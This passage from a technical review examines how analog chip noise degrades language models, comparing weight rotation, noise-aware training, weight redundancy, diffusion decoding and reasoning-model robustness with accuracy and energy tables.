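| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | 68.4% | 24.9% | 26.5% | 61.2% | 83% |
| Qwen3 8B (8 billion) | 70.7% | 24.4% | 52.4% | 63.1% | 83% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 74.4% | 31.5% | 26.6% | 70.9% | 93% |

Larger models recovered more, as in the studies of weight noise on exact digital hardware. Most unmodified models did no better than guessing, but coarse ADCs with one shared range caused much of that loss in accuracy, so the scores in that column don't measure tolerance to device noise alone.

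The simulations also helped all the language models, including the unmodified ones, by computing the first token of each prompt once on exact hardware and storing the result for later tokens to use. This is the same formatting token in every prompt, and in Qwen3 1.7B it produces an input of 17,616 to one early layer, while the other tokens' inputs reach only 9.0. A DAC range wide enough to include that value would round the rest very coarsely. Computing the token exactly lowered the model's perplexity from about 229 to about 22 in a test on Wikipedia text.

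### Comparison with noise-aware training

Karfakis and Gupta also recreated the simulation in which Büchel and colleagues tested their noise-trained models. The original models scored higher under noise in this version than Büchel and colleagues reported, so Karfakis and Gupta raised the programming noise by 10% to match the reported scores. This made the test harder for their own method. The table shows the average over the same four tests. Phi-3-mini's scores are higher here than in the previous table, partly because this comparison scores the ARC tests as Büchel and colleagues did.

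| Model | Exact hardware | Unmodified | Rewritten, no training | Noise-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 82.3% | 72.9% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.4% | 36.4% | 42.8% | 45.5% |

The rewriting recovered about 59% of Phi-3-mini's loss and about half of Llama's. The rewritten Phi-3-mini performed nearly as well as the model with noise-aware training. It was slightly ahead on the easy ARC questions (90.2% against 89.8%) and 3.3 points behind on HellaSwag. Across ten simulated chips per model, the standard deviation was 0.5 points for Phi-3-mini and 1.5 for Llama.

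The method did equally well on image classifiers. On simulated phase-change memory, ResNet-50 scored 73.7%, compared with 74.7% with Rasch and colleagues' noise-aware training. On resistive memory, it scored 72.8%, compared with 72.4%. For this comparison, the researchers also fitted the digital scales and batch normalisation settings to training data, as Rasch and colleagues had done, but left the analog weights untrained.

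All four language tests are multiple-choice and scored by likelihood, so the model never writes an answer. Noise-trained models lost far more accuracy on GSM8K, which requires written solutions to math problems, than on tests like these. The rewritten models have no published GSM8K score, so their near-tie with noise-aware training may not hold for long answers.

### What the rewriting costs

The rewriting adds less than 1% to the number of operations. Multiplying by a Hadamard matrix takes only additions, about seven per number for a block of 256, so reversing the rotation of 4,096 outputs takes about 29,000 additions. A tile array for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix does 16.8 million multiplications. The rewriting could add more than 1% to energy use, since digital operations use much more energy than analog ones. Karfakis and Gupta leave the effect on a whole system to future work.

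The chip can save some of that overhead elsewhere. With one weight scale and one ADC range per tile, the rewritten models matched or beat unmodified models with separate settings for every column. Sharing the ADC range avoids extra circuits about as large as the ADCs. The rewritten models also need less frequent reprogramming. Over five days of simulated drift, the rewritten vision models lost at most 1.7 points, while the unmodified ones collapsed. Qwen3 1.7B lost more than the rewritten vision models did.

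In the same simulations, the optimised programming recipes of Mackin and colleagues worked well against device noise on vision models, but they can't correct converter errors and failed on two vision transformers with 4-bit ADCs.

### Storing each weight several times

The simplest method is to store a weight n times and average the copies. If each copy has an independent error with standard deviation s, the average has an error of

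s / √n

Averaging copies of a noisy weight reduces the random error by the square root of the number of copies, so four copies halve it and sixteen cut it to a quarter. Measurements on real devices support this rule. *Mixed-Precision In-Memory Computing* (2017) reports that the error of multiplications on a phase-change chip fell as one over the square root of the number averaged. In *Neuromorphic computing with multi-memristive synapses* (2018), Boybat, Le Gallo and colleagues built weights from one, three and seven phase-change devices. The variance of the weight change caused by programming pulses grew in proportion to the number of devices, so the random part of the change shrank relative to the total by the square root of that number.

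The copies have to be separate devices, because repeated reads of one device don't reduce its programming error. *Memristor-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) describes an alternative that needs no extra devices, which is to run a layer several times and average the outputs. This assumes that the devices hold the right weights on average.

Storing several copies of a number can also make up for stuck devices. Pedretti, Mannocci and colleagues, in *Redundancy and analogue slicing for precise in-memory machine learning*, used up to four resistive devices per number on a real chip. If one of two copies is stuck at zero, the circuit can set the other to twice its target, provided that value is within range. Their programming method reads the average of all the copies after each pulse and adjusts the working ones. This cut the error by more than half compared with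 programming each copy separately. They then measured the remaining error and stored a magnified correction in extra devices, which reduced the error to 0.4 µS on a scale of 100 µS.

The chip's background noise, however, was 1.5 µS. Single devices of this kind fluctuate by less than 0.5 µS, so most of the noise probably came from the surrounding circuits. Background noise and programming error together come to about 1.55 µS, and even perfect programming would lower that only to 1.5 µS. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the copies share, such as a converter that reads low, a voltage loss, or the average drift of the array.

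In *Layer Ensemble Averaging for Improving Memristor-Based Artificial Neural Network Performance*, Yousuf, Hoskins and colleagues (2024) tested redundancy on a whole network, using a chip with 20,000 resistive devices. They programmed several copies of each layer and averaged only the rows with no stuck devices. With three good copies of each row, average accuracy on two small classification tasks rose from 61% to 72%, within 1 point of the accuracy in software. Further copies added almost nothing. In simulation, the method worked with up to 35% of devices stuck. The network had only 138 weights, so the chip had plenty of spare devices, which a chip holding a language model wouldn't have.

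Space grows in proportion to the number of copies, while independent errors fall only with its square root. Halving these errors therefore takes four copies of every weight, which would raise the number of 64-tile chips that BERT needs from about 20 to about 80. A language model with three billion weights would need about 2,900 chips for four copies. Matching the 2.9-fold reduction that rotations gave Qwen3 1.7B under peak-scaled noise would take about eight copies.

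Bit slicing also uses several devices per weight, but it stores a different digit of the weight in each, so their errors don't average out. If the coarse digit counts sixteen times as much as the fine one, the chip multiplies the coarse device's error by sixteen too. Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, in *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, call this noise amplification a major drawback of slicing. The correction that Pedretti and colleagues store works better because they calculate it after measuring the error in the first set of devices.

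*Committee machines* proposes replacing one network with several smaller ones and averaging their outputs, which needs hardly any extra devices. This improved accuracy in simulations based on measurements of three types of device. But each smaller network needs its own training, so the method doesn't help with an existing language model. For such a model, copying only some parts takes fewer devices than copying all of it. Zhou and colleagues copy the most heavily used experts in mixture-of-experts models, and Wu and colleagues copy selected layers of a reasoning model.

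## Why might text generation suffer more than classification?

Device noise seems to reduce language models' accuracy more when they write an answer than when they choose one. Even after noise-aware training, Phi-3-mini lost far more accuracy on GSM8K, where it writes out solutions, than on the tests scored by likelihood. The usual explanation is that errors compound over the hundreds of tokens in a written answer.

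### How errors compound

While a model writes an answer, the same error map shifts the scores used to choose each token. Where the top two tokens are nearly tied, the model may write a different one, which is called a flip. The new token then becomes context for everything that follows. If a model solving a problem about 3 boxes of 12 eggs writes "3 + 12" instead of "3 × 12", the answer will be wrong even if every later step is correct.

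A rough calculation shows how quickly this could matter. Suppose 3% of tokens are close calls that flip about a third of the time, like the earlier example with a margin of 0.3. Then about 1% of all tokens flip. If the model never recovers from one flip in ten, the chance of an unrecoverable error is e = 0.1% per token. If the errors are independent, the chance that a text of n tokens contains none is

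P = (1 − e)^n

| Unrecoverable errors per token | 1 token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90.5% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 61% |
| 0.001% | 99.999% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 95% |

A classifier makes one decision, so an error rate of 0.1% hardly affects it. The same rate per token would ruin almost every 5,000-token answer if the model couldn't recover from its errors. To have a 99% chance of success at that length, a model could make only about one such error per 500,000 tokens.

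This argument predates the interest in analog chips. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) credits its best-known form to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then disputes it. The argument builds on exposure bias, where a model learns from correct text but later has to continue its own imperfect text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reports that the extra errors from this mismatch grew almost in proportion to text length.

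### Flipped bits in digital hardware

Studies of faulty digital hardware have directly compared tasks where a model chooses an answer with tasks where it writes one. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, flipped one or two bits at a time in models with about 7 or 8 billion weights. Scores fell by an average of 1.65% on multiple-choice tests and 3.2% on tests that required writing. The largest drop was 3.85%, on GSM8K. In one solution, a fault turned a plus sign into a minus sign in the second step, and the final answer was wrong.

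Computing faults have fewer chances to change the answer on a multiple-choice test. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, models answered with a letter, so only the first token counted. Faults during that token lowered average accuracy on the ARC science questions from 76.3% to 73.4%, while faults during later tokens left it at 76.2%.

The ranking of tasks varies between studies. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports that GSM8K was relatively robust and that long-text generation was more vulnerable. These studies support the idea that generating text exposes a model to more harm, but they can't show how much harm to expect on an analog chip, because a flipped bit can change one weight enormously, whereas device noise changes every weight a little.

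Sun and colleagues found only a twofold gap, although a written solution contains many more decisions than a multiple-choice answer. The gap is smaller than the formula predicts partly because many of the faults they studied affected only one moment of the computation, and partly because the formula's assumptions are too pessimistic.

### Most flips are harmless

Rounding differences alone can change which token a model picks. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models on different types and numbers of GPUs and with different batch sizes. The models always picked the most probable token, so their answers should have been identical, but each set-up adds numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In one example, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

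With a common 16-bit number format, more than 90% of a small reasoning model's answers to MATH-500 diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. Yet accuracy in the 16-bit runs varied across 12 set-ups with a standard deviation of only about 1 point. Either most of the diverging answers were as good as the originals, or the gains and losses cancelled out. Device noise is much stronger than rounding error, so it can also change tokens that had a clear lead over the alternatives, and those changes may do more harm.

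A comparison of two models gives a sense of how often a different token changes the meaning of a text. Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*, took 7.6 million tokens written by a reasoning model with 32 billion weights and checked which token a model with 1.5 billion weights would have chosen at each point. The smaller model chose a different token 10.8% of the time. The researchers let the large model continue from each different token to the end of the sentence, and a third model judged whether the meaning had changed. It had changed for 4.9% of all tokens, and the other differences were harmless, such as "let us" for "let's". In mathematics, the smaller model chose a different token 6.8% of the time, and the meaning changed for 2.8% of all tokens.

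So more than half of the disagreements did no harm, but the rest were enough to reduce accuracy. The large model solved 4.8 times as many problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, as the small model did on its own. The small model's choices reflect weaker knowledge as well as chance, so the harmful share may be different for flips caused by device noise.

### Errors are not spread evenly

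Some tokens matter much more than others. *Not All Errors Are Equal* tested one GSM8K problem, injecting 100 faults at every fourth token from the 4th to the 64th. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most positions but fell by up to 10% at two. Errors at early tokens were also harder to recover from, probably because those tokens set up the problem and later ones fill in the details.

Arbuzov and colleagues therefore split the formula into k key tokens, which depend on distant context, and the remaining n − k tokens:

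P ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_other)^(n − k)

They cite evidence that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text are key tokens, but confining errors to those tokens doesn't by itself make long answers more likely to succeed. A text of 5,000 tokens would have 450 key tokens. If every unrecoverable error falls on those tokens, at a rate of 1.1% each, the average is still 0.1% per token and the chance of success is still 0.7%. The chance of success improves only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. With 50 key tokens at the same rate, it would be about 58%.

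Arbuzov and colleagues expect such slow growth but concede that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark. Slow growth seems plausible for an essay that keeps explaining the same few facts, but less plausible for a long calculation in which each line uses the result of the previous one.

Errors on an analog chip also aren't independent, because the same error map acts on every token. Suppose half of all problems avoid the chip's weaknesses, and the other half have an unrecoverable error rate of 0.2% per token. The average rate is still 0.1%, but about 50% of 5,000-token answers avoid an unrecoverable error, compared with 0.7% if every problem had the average rate. However, new attempts at an affected problem tend to fail for the same reason. This may be why Phi-3-mini's accuracy gap on MATH-500 hardly shrank when Büchel and colleagues sampled 256 answers per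 problem.

### Models can correct some mistakes

The formula counts only unrecoverable errors, so its result depends on how often a model corrects its own mistakes. Researchers usually test this by inserting a mistake into a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that every model tested sometimes recovered, but that all except the reasoning model R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

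A model can have the ability to correct errors without using it. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7% on problems with inserted errors when its reasoning mode was off and 84.3% when it was on. Adding the word "Wait" after the error raised the score with reasoning off to 86.8%. But *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that four ordinary models solved fewer than 40% of such problems even when they had the error's location.

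A model can also reach the right answer despite an error it never mentions. According to *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), versions of R1 gave the right final answer to 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems with the inserted error still in their reasoning.

These experiments used models with exact weights. On an analog chip, a model would have to notice its mistakes using the same faulty weights that caused them. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* They flipped two bits in one weight and left the damage in place while the model worked through a task with software tools. When the fault led to a badly formed request to a tool, two Qwen models still completed about a quarter of the tasks, and a Granite model completed 3%. Models never recovered once they began repeating a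 single token.

Writing out the reasoning still helped in the bit-flip experiments of Sun and colleagues. On GSM8K, two models with a permanently damaged weight kept about 90% of their accuracy when they wrote out their steps, and less when they had to answer immediately. A longer answer therefore gives a model more chances both to make mistakes and to correct them. The balance could be different for analog noise, which disturbs all the weights at once.

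### Models that can put off a decision

Feng and colleagues tested the compounding explanation by comparing ordinary autoregressive models with diffusion language models. A diffusion language model starts with every position masked. In each round it predicts all the masked tokens, keeps the most confident predictions and leaves the rest masked. If noise makes "water" and "wine" almost equally likely in one position, the model can fill in the surrounding words first, which may make one of the two clearly more likely. An autoregressive model has to choose immediately, based only on the words to the left.

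They tested two open models, each with about 8 billion weights, on GSM8K at a noise level of 0.15, which matches their flash-memory chips. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 51.2% for Llama-3, the autoregressive model, and from 70.2% to 62.8% for LLaDA, the diffusion model. Llama-3 had trained on 6.5 times as much text and was more accurate without noise, but with noise it scored 11.6 points lower than LLaDA.

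They also trained small models of both kinds, matched in size, and measured their loss on text. The last column of the table gives the noise level at which each model reached a provisional limit of 2% degradation.

| Model | Exact hardware | Noisy chips | Relative change | Tolerated noise level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 45 million weights | loss 3.412 | loss 3.451 | +1.14% | 0.19 |
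| Diffusion, 45 million weights | loss 3.465 | loss 3.494 | +0.84% | 0.27 |
| Autoregressive, 125 million weights | loss 3.183 | loss 3.207 | +0.75% | 0.28 |
| Diffusion, 125 million weights | loss 3.236 | loss 3.242 | +0.19% | 0.58 |
| Llama-3 8B | 74.8% solved | 51.2% solved | −31.6% | 0.03 |
| LLaDA 8B | 70.2% solved | 62.8% solved | −10.5% | 0.09 |

The diffusion models tolerated between 1.4 and 3 times as much noise. But the results for the small models aren't evidence that errors compound, because a model tested on a fixed text never receives its own mistakes as input. The diffusion models must have had some other advantage, perhaps that they can also use the words after a gap.

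A wider simulation gave similar results. At a noise level of 0.3, two diffusion models beat two autoregressive models on all eight benchmarks, by 45 points on GSM8K and by 20 points on the harder ARC questions. The largest gap is on a test that requires a long answer, as expected if errors compound. But compounding is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap on ARC, which is multiple-choice.

### Why waiting might help

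Diffusion models run many rounds, so they might average out the noise. Feng and colleagues tested this by comparing one error map kept for all rounds with a new map drawn for each round. If the models were averaging out the noise, they should have done better with new maps, but new maps gave no consistent advantage.

The researchers then tested whether the timing of a decision matters by forcing a diffusion model to settle a token in a chosen round and measuring how much the text mismatched afterwards. They kept the prompt, the noise and the number of rounds the same. Moving the forced decision from round 0 to round 8 reduced the mismatch from 0.835 to 0.265 in the 45-million-weight model and from 0.85 to 0.30 in the 125-million-weight model. This is the most direct evidence that early decisions spread errors, although part of the drop may occur simply because fewer positions are still open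 in round 8, so fewer can change.

A third test showed the model more and more of the correct text around a gap and measured the margin between the correct token and its strongest rival. The margin grew steadily, with or without noise. Noise lowered it by at most 0.54 on the natural-log scale, which divides the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities by about 1.7, and the added context raised it by much more. When random text replaced the correct context, almost no margin remained. Waiting to fill a gap therefore helps only if the words the model fills in first are mostly right.

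### Limits of the comparison

The two 8-billion-weight models generate text differently, but they were also trained on different data. Feng and colleagues gave LLaDA five worked examples in its prompt and Llama-3 eight, following each model's usual test procedure. The chips computed only the matrix products. The 2% limits are provisional, so the claim of up to three times more tolerance is less certain than the accuracy scores.

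Waiting also costs time and energy. The table shows LLaDA on GSM8K with different numbers of rounds.

| Rounds | Exact hardware | Noisy chips | Time per answer | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.73 s | 410 mJ |
| 128 | 64.2% | 50.3% | 1.42 s | 801 mJ |
| 256 | 70.2% | 62.8% | 2.81 s | 1,590 mJ |
| 512 | 74.1% | 71.2% | 5.58 s | 3,150 mJ |

With 512 rounds, LLaDA loses only 2.9 points to noise, but each answer takes about twice as much time and energy as with 256. With 128 rounds or fewer, LLaDA does no better than Llama-3 on the noisy chips. Feng and colleagues don't report Llama-3's time or energy, so their results don't show which model solves more problems for the same energy.

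### Small rises in loss and large drops in solved problems

At the same noise level, the loss of the autoregressive model with 125 million weights rose by only 0.75%, while Llama-3 solved almost a third fewer problems. These are different models, so the figures don't show how much loss corresponds to a given drop in accuracy. But a small rise in loss can have a large effect on long texts. A rise from 3.183 to 3.207 means the probability of the correct next token falls by about 2.4% on average. Over 100 tokens, these falls compound, and the probability of writing exactly the same text drops by about 91%.

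That figure overstates the harm, since many different texts lead to the right answer, but it explains why loss is a poor guide to the quality of written answers. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* similarly concludes that perplexity does not capture the errors that build up during generation. A chip designer who accepts a 1% rise in loss as harmless could end up with a model that solves far fewer problems.

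### Early errors in image generation

Image generators show more clearly how errors can build up when a model uses the same error map repeatedly. An image diffusion model starts from random pixels and removes some of the randomness at each step, running the same network every time. In *ASSERT*, Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated such models with device noise fitted to measurements of flash-memory chips and checked against 100 chips. They measured image quality by FID, which is the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so a lower score is better.

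First, they applied the device errors during only part of a 100-step process. Errors in the first 20 steps did the most harm, and errors in the last 20 did much less. The early steps set the image's overall structure, and every later step builds on it, much as later tokens in a text build on earlier ones.

After a certain point, more steps made the noisy images worse. The table shows FID on small photographs. The last column is for ASSERT, the researchers' own method, which adds randomness in the early steps and gradually removes it.

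| Steps | Exact hardware | Noisy | Noisy, with early randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.7 | 29.4 | 20.2 |
| 50 | 7.2 | 16.3 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 33.5 | 5.9 |
| 500 | 4.3 | 163.4 | 21.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 182.6 | 80.4 |

Feng, Xie and colleagues attribute this to the fixed error map. The same weight errors push the image in similar directions at each step, so their effects add up, as they may in ALBERT's repeated layers. Fresh randomness changes the image that the network receives, so the same errors push it in more varied directions. The improvement with randomness fits this explanation, but the researchers did not measure the directions.

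In text, by contrast, more rounds helped LLaDA. A likely reason is that text consists of separate tokens. A small error in a score disappears if the model still picks the same token, whereas every small pixel error in an image carries over to the next step. LLaDA's accuracy was still rising at 512 rounds, the most that Feng and colleagues tried, so their results don't show whether more rounds would eventually reduce accuracy on text too.

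## What happens to reasoning models when their weights are noisy?

Small reasoning models lose most of their ability to solve hard mathematics problems at noise levels that current memory devices can easily reach. Many of their answers also run on without reaching a result, which can cancel the analog chip's energy savings. Most of the evidence comes from simulations by Wu and colleagues, who tested three models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights.

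### Results on three benchmarks

The main model, Qwen3 0.6B, is the smallest in a family from Alibaba. It has an optional thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Wu and colleagues left this mode off in their main test, so those results show how noise affects ordinary worked solutions, not long chains of reasoning.

They added peak-scaled noise at levels of 0.005, 0.01, 0.015 and 0.02 to each block of 64 by 64 weights. Every noisy run also included random bit flips at a rate of 1% to simulate stuck devices. They ran each setting five times and sampled eight answers to every question. The table gives scores in percent, with the standard deviation between runs.

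| Test | Measure | Exact hardware | Noise level 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | average of the eight answers | 57.1 ± 0.6 | 39.8 ± 2.2 |
| IFEval | at least one of eight correct | 74.1 ± 0.3 | 63.0 ± 1.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | average of the eight answers | 27.0 ± 1.9 | 14.7 ± 7.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | majority vote of eight | 30.3 ± 2.1 | 13.9 ± 7.3 |
| MATH-500 | average of the eight answers | 51.5 ± 1.6 | 11.4 ± 2.6 |
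| MATH-500 | at least one of eight correct | 78.4 ± 0.6 | 30.9 ± 4.9 |

The model kept 70% of its average score on IFEval but only 22% on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the many dependent steps in mathematics, which fits the argument that errors compound. But the scoring may also widen the gap, because some IFEval instructions, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas, are easy to meet even in a muddled answer.

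GPQA-Diamond offers four options per question, so guessing gives 25%, and the clean model was barely better than that. Even with no knowledge of science, a model that picked an option every time would score about 25%, so the fall to 14.7% probably means that roughly two in five answers contained no option the scoring program could read. Scores also varied widely between runs. One standard deviation either side of the average spans 7% to 22%, so the damage depended heavily on which error map the simulation drew.

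Sampling eight answers per problem didn't make up for the noise. At least one answer was correct on 30.9% of MATH-500 problems, compared with the 62% expected if every attempt had an independent 11.4% chance of success. Successes were probably concentrated on the easier problems, which would explain the gap.

The bit flips caused little of the harm. On their own, bit flips at the 1% rate lowered the average MATH-500 score from 51.5% to 47.5%. At 0.5%, which Wu and colleagues consider typical, the score was 50.5%, within about one standard deviation of the clean result. Real stuck devices would probably do more damage, because their errors are larger.

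### A small gain at the lowest noise level

One score, the share of IFEval prompts with at least one correct answer, rose from 73.9% to 75.3% at a noise level of 0.005, a gain of about seven prompts out of 541. Wu and colleagues suggest that slight noise can act as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. That explanation is hard to accept because no training took place.

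The gain is probably larger than the variation between runs. The score's standard deviation was 0.3 points without noise and 1.2 points at the highest noise level, so an average of five runs is uncertain by about 0.1 to 0.5 points. But the gain is the best result among six measures, and most of the others fell as soon as noise was added. Wu and colleagues also give the clean MATH-500 score on the same measure as 77.4% in one place and 78.4% in another, a difference nearly as large as the gain.

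The measure can also rise when answers become more varied without becoming better. Suppose a model always gets one prompt right and another wrong. Its average is 50%, and half of the prompts have a correct answer. If it instead gets each prompt right half the time, the average is still 50%, but each prompt has a 99.6% chance of at least one correct answer among eight. The bit flips alone lowered the average IFEval score by 1.4 points, so at a noise level of 0.005 the average probably fell while this measure rose.

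Random weight changes can bring real gains, as Gan and Isola found, but mainly in much larger models.

### How strong is a noise level of 0.02?

An effective precision in bits makes it possible to compare these levels with real devices. A digital chip with b bits divides the range from −w_max to w_max into 2^b steps, and rounding to the nearest step causes a typical error of the step size divided by √12. Karfakis and Gupta turn this around to express any weight error s as a number of bits:

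effective bits = log2( 2 w_max / (√12 × s) )

With peak-scaled noise, s is σ × w_max, so the largest weight cancels and the formula becomes log2(0.577 / σ). A noise level of 0.02 corresponds to 4.9 effective bits, and 0.01 corresponds to 5.9. Karfakis and Gupta computed the effective bits of simulated devices at different ages, and the same formula converts those into equivalent noise levels.

| Simulated device | 1 second | 1 hour | 1 day | 5 days |
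|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change memory, average drift corrected | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| Resistive memory | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.035 |

So the strongest noise that Wu and colleagues tested is milder than either device would produce an hour after programming. The conversion is approximate, because Karfakis and Gupta used a vision transformer's weights and 512-by-512 tiles. In a model with more outliers, most devices would be near zero conductance, where phase-change memory makes smaller errors. Devices that drift less would also have smaller errors. But Wu and colleagues left out converter errors, which a real chip would add.

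### Answers that never end

Wu and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 4.5 sort the wrong MATH-500 answers into numerical errors, flawed logic, missing final answers and other errors. As the noise grew, the tested model more often lost track of its solution and kept writing without finishing it, so the share of wrong answers with no final answer increased. These unfinished answers account for a large part of the lost accuracy. The labels depend on Claude's judgement alone, and the line between flawed logic and incoherent text is vague.

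A language model ends an answer by choosing a special end token, just as it chooses any other token. Noise could make the model choose a different token where it would normally stop. The model could then keep repeating itself, because a phrase that already appears several times in the text becomes more likely to appear again. Wu and colleagues did not test these explanations.

Long answers cost energy. Without noise, the simulated chip used 0.03 joules per MATH-500 problem, compared with 1.43 for a graphics processor, a 48-fold advantage. At a noise level of 0.005 it used 0.04 joules, and at 0.02 it used 2.63, nearly twice as much as the graphics processor. Since the noisy chip also solved far fewer problems, the gap per correct answer is wider:

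- graphics processor: 1.43 J / 0.515 ≈ 2.8 J
- analog chip without noise: 0.03 J / 0.515 ≈ 0.06 J
- analog chip at a noise level of 0.02: 2.63 J / 0.114 ≈ 23 J

A few runaway answers can make the average answer much longer. Wu and colleagues allowed up to about 32,000 tokens per answer. If a normal solution takes 600 tokens and one answer in ten runs to the limit, the average length rises to about 3,700 tokens, more than six times as long. Most runaway answers fail anyway, so a program that detects repetition and stops the model would probably save much of the energy with little loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues don't include this among their remedies.

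### Thinking mode

The study's closest test of long reasoning is Qwen3's thinking mode. On MATH-500, the 0.6B model scored higher with thinking on than off at noise levels up to 0.01. This shows that a long chain of thought can still work with mild weight errors. It doesn't by itself show that long reasoning is more robust, because thinking mode usually scores higher without noise too.

Above a noise level of 0.01, the benefit of thinking mode shrank quickly, and by 0.02 the share of tokens in the thinking section had fallen to nearly zero. The model still produced a lot of text, but no reasoning. It repeatedly opened and closed thinking sections without writing anything in them, or repeated a sentence announcing the final answer. Wu and colleagues recommend thinking mode only at noise levels up to 0.01 and warn that it can do harm above 0.015.

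By the conversion above, even a noise level of 0.01 is hard to reach. Both simulated devices exceed it one second after programming, so using this model's thinking mode would require better devices, several copies of each weight, or a method such as rotating the weights.

Thinking mode also produces 5 to 18 times as many tokens as ordinary mode. If energy grows in proportion to length, a thinking answer at a noise level of 0.005 would take 0.2 to 0.7 joules, still less than the graphics processor needs for a short answer. Length matters less for energy at low noise because the analog chip uses so much less energy per token to begin with.

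### Worked examples in the prompt

Another remedy is to put worked examples in the prompt, which requires no change to the model or the chip. Wu and colleagues placed two problems before each MATH-500 question, with step-by-step solutions written by Qwen3-Max, a much larger model. The examples lowered accuracy at every noise level, including on exact hardware, but made the answers shorter.

At a noise level of 0.02, the examples in the prompt cut the energy per problem from 2.63 to 0.60 joules but slightly lowered accuracy. At 0.015 and below, the extra energy used to process the longer prompt offset the savings from shorter answers. The examples seem to show the model how a solution should end, so they limit runaway answers more than they improve the reasoning.

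### Copying parts of the network

Copying weights was the only remedy that restored much accuracy at the highest noise level. Wu and colleagues stored two or four copies of parts of Qwen3 0.6B and averaged the copies' outputs. They tried copying all the attention matrices, all the feed-forward matrices, or one group of seven of the model's 28 layers. The last column shows the gain in MATH-500 score divided by the extra chip area.

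| Copied part | Chip area (mm²) | Energy per problem (J) | MATH-500 average | Points gained per extra mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 | 2.63 | 11.4% | |
| Attention, 2 copies | 103 | 1.81 | 18.6% | 0.26 |
| Attention, 4 copies | 160 | 0.45 | 25.1% | 0.16 |
| Feed-forward, 2 copies | 114 | 0.69 | 21.6% | 0.26 |
| Feed-forward, 4 copies | 193 | 0.22 | 30.1% | 0.16 |
| Layers 1–7, 2 copies | 91 | 1.94 | 17.7% | 0.39 |
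| Layers 8–14, 2 copies | 91 | 1.79 | 13.1% | 0.11 |
| Layers 15–21, 2 copies | 91 | 1.20 | 15.2% | 0.24 |
| Layers 22–28, 2 copies | 91 | 4.58 | 10.9% | −0.03 |

Copying the feed-forward matrices gave the highest scores, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it is particularly effective. But it raised scores no more per square millimetre than copying the attention matrices did.

Copying the feed-forward matrices made the chip do more work for each token but saved energy overall, because the answers became shorter again. With four copies, the chip used 0.22 joules per problem, or about 0.7 joules per correct answer, a quarter of the graphics processor's 2.8. The model still solved only 30.1% of the problems, compared with 51.5% on exact hardware.

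The evidence for copying the early layers first comes mainly from MATH-500. Copying layers 1 to 7 gained 6.3 points on that test, several times what chance variation between runs would explain, while the gain from layers 8 to 14 was small enough to be chance. On IFEval, all four groups scored between 42% and 45%, with standard deviations of up to 5.6 points, so the results don't distinguish them. On GPQA-Diamond, the middle groups scored slightly higher than the first. The drop after copying the last seven layers could also be chance. Some of the large rise in energy is probably chance as well, since a few runaway answers can dominate the average.

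Wu and colleagues then tried one simple rule on two other models, again at a noise level of 0.02. They stored four copies of the first quarter of the layers and one copy of the rest, which increased chip area by about 70%.

| Model and test | Exact hardware | Noisy | Noisy, early layers copied | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, IFEval | 67.1% | 40.9% | 59.9% | 73% |
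| Qwen3 1.7B, GPQA-Diamond | 29.9% | 10.5% | 26.7% | 84% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, MATH-500 | 74.0% | 19.0% | 53.8% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 50.0% | 39.9% | 47.4% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPQA-Diamond | 23.2% | 17.4% | 18.7% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 | 15.8% | 7.6% | 8.5% | 11% |

Four copies remove three quarters of the noise variance in a quarter of the layers, so the total variance falls by only about 19%. If every layer mattered equally, it would be surprising for such a small reduction to recover 63% of Qwen3 1.7B's loss. Either the early layers cause much more than their share of the damage, or the model was just past the point where its performance collapses, and a little less noise brought it back. Tests at several noise levels could separate the two explanations.

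Energy per problem fell from 7.2 to 0.3 joules for Qwen3 1.7B. The graphics processor used 4.6 joules. Llama gained little on mathematics, but it solved few of the problems even on exact hardware. Wu and colleagues do not report the spread between runs for these two models.

### Comparison with larger models

No published study seems to have tested analog weight noise on a reasoning model with more than 1.7 billion weights. The closest results come from ordinary language models that write out their solutions, and comparing them requires converting the noise levels into matrix-vector multiplication (MVM) errors.

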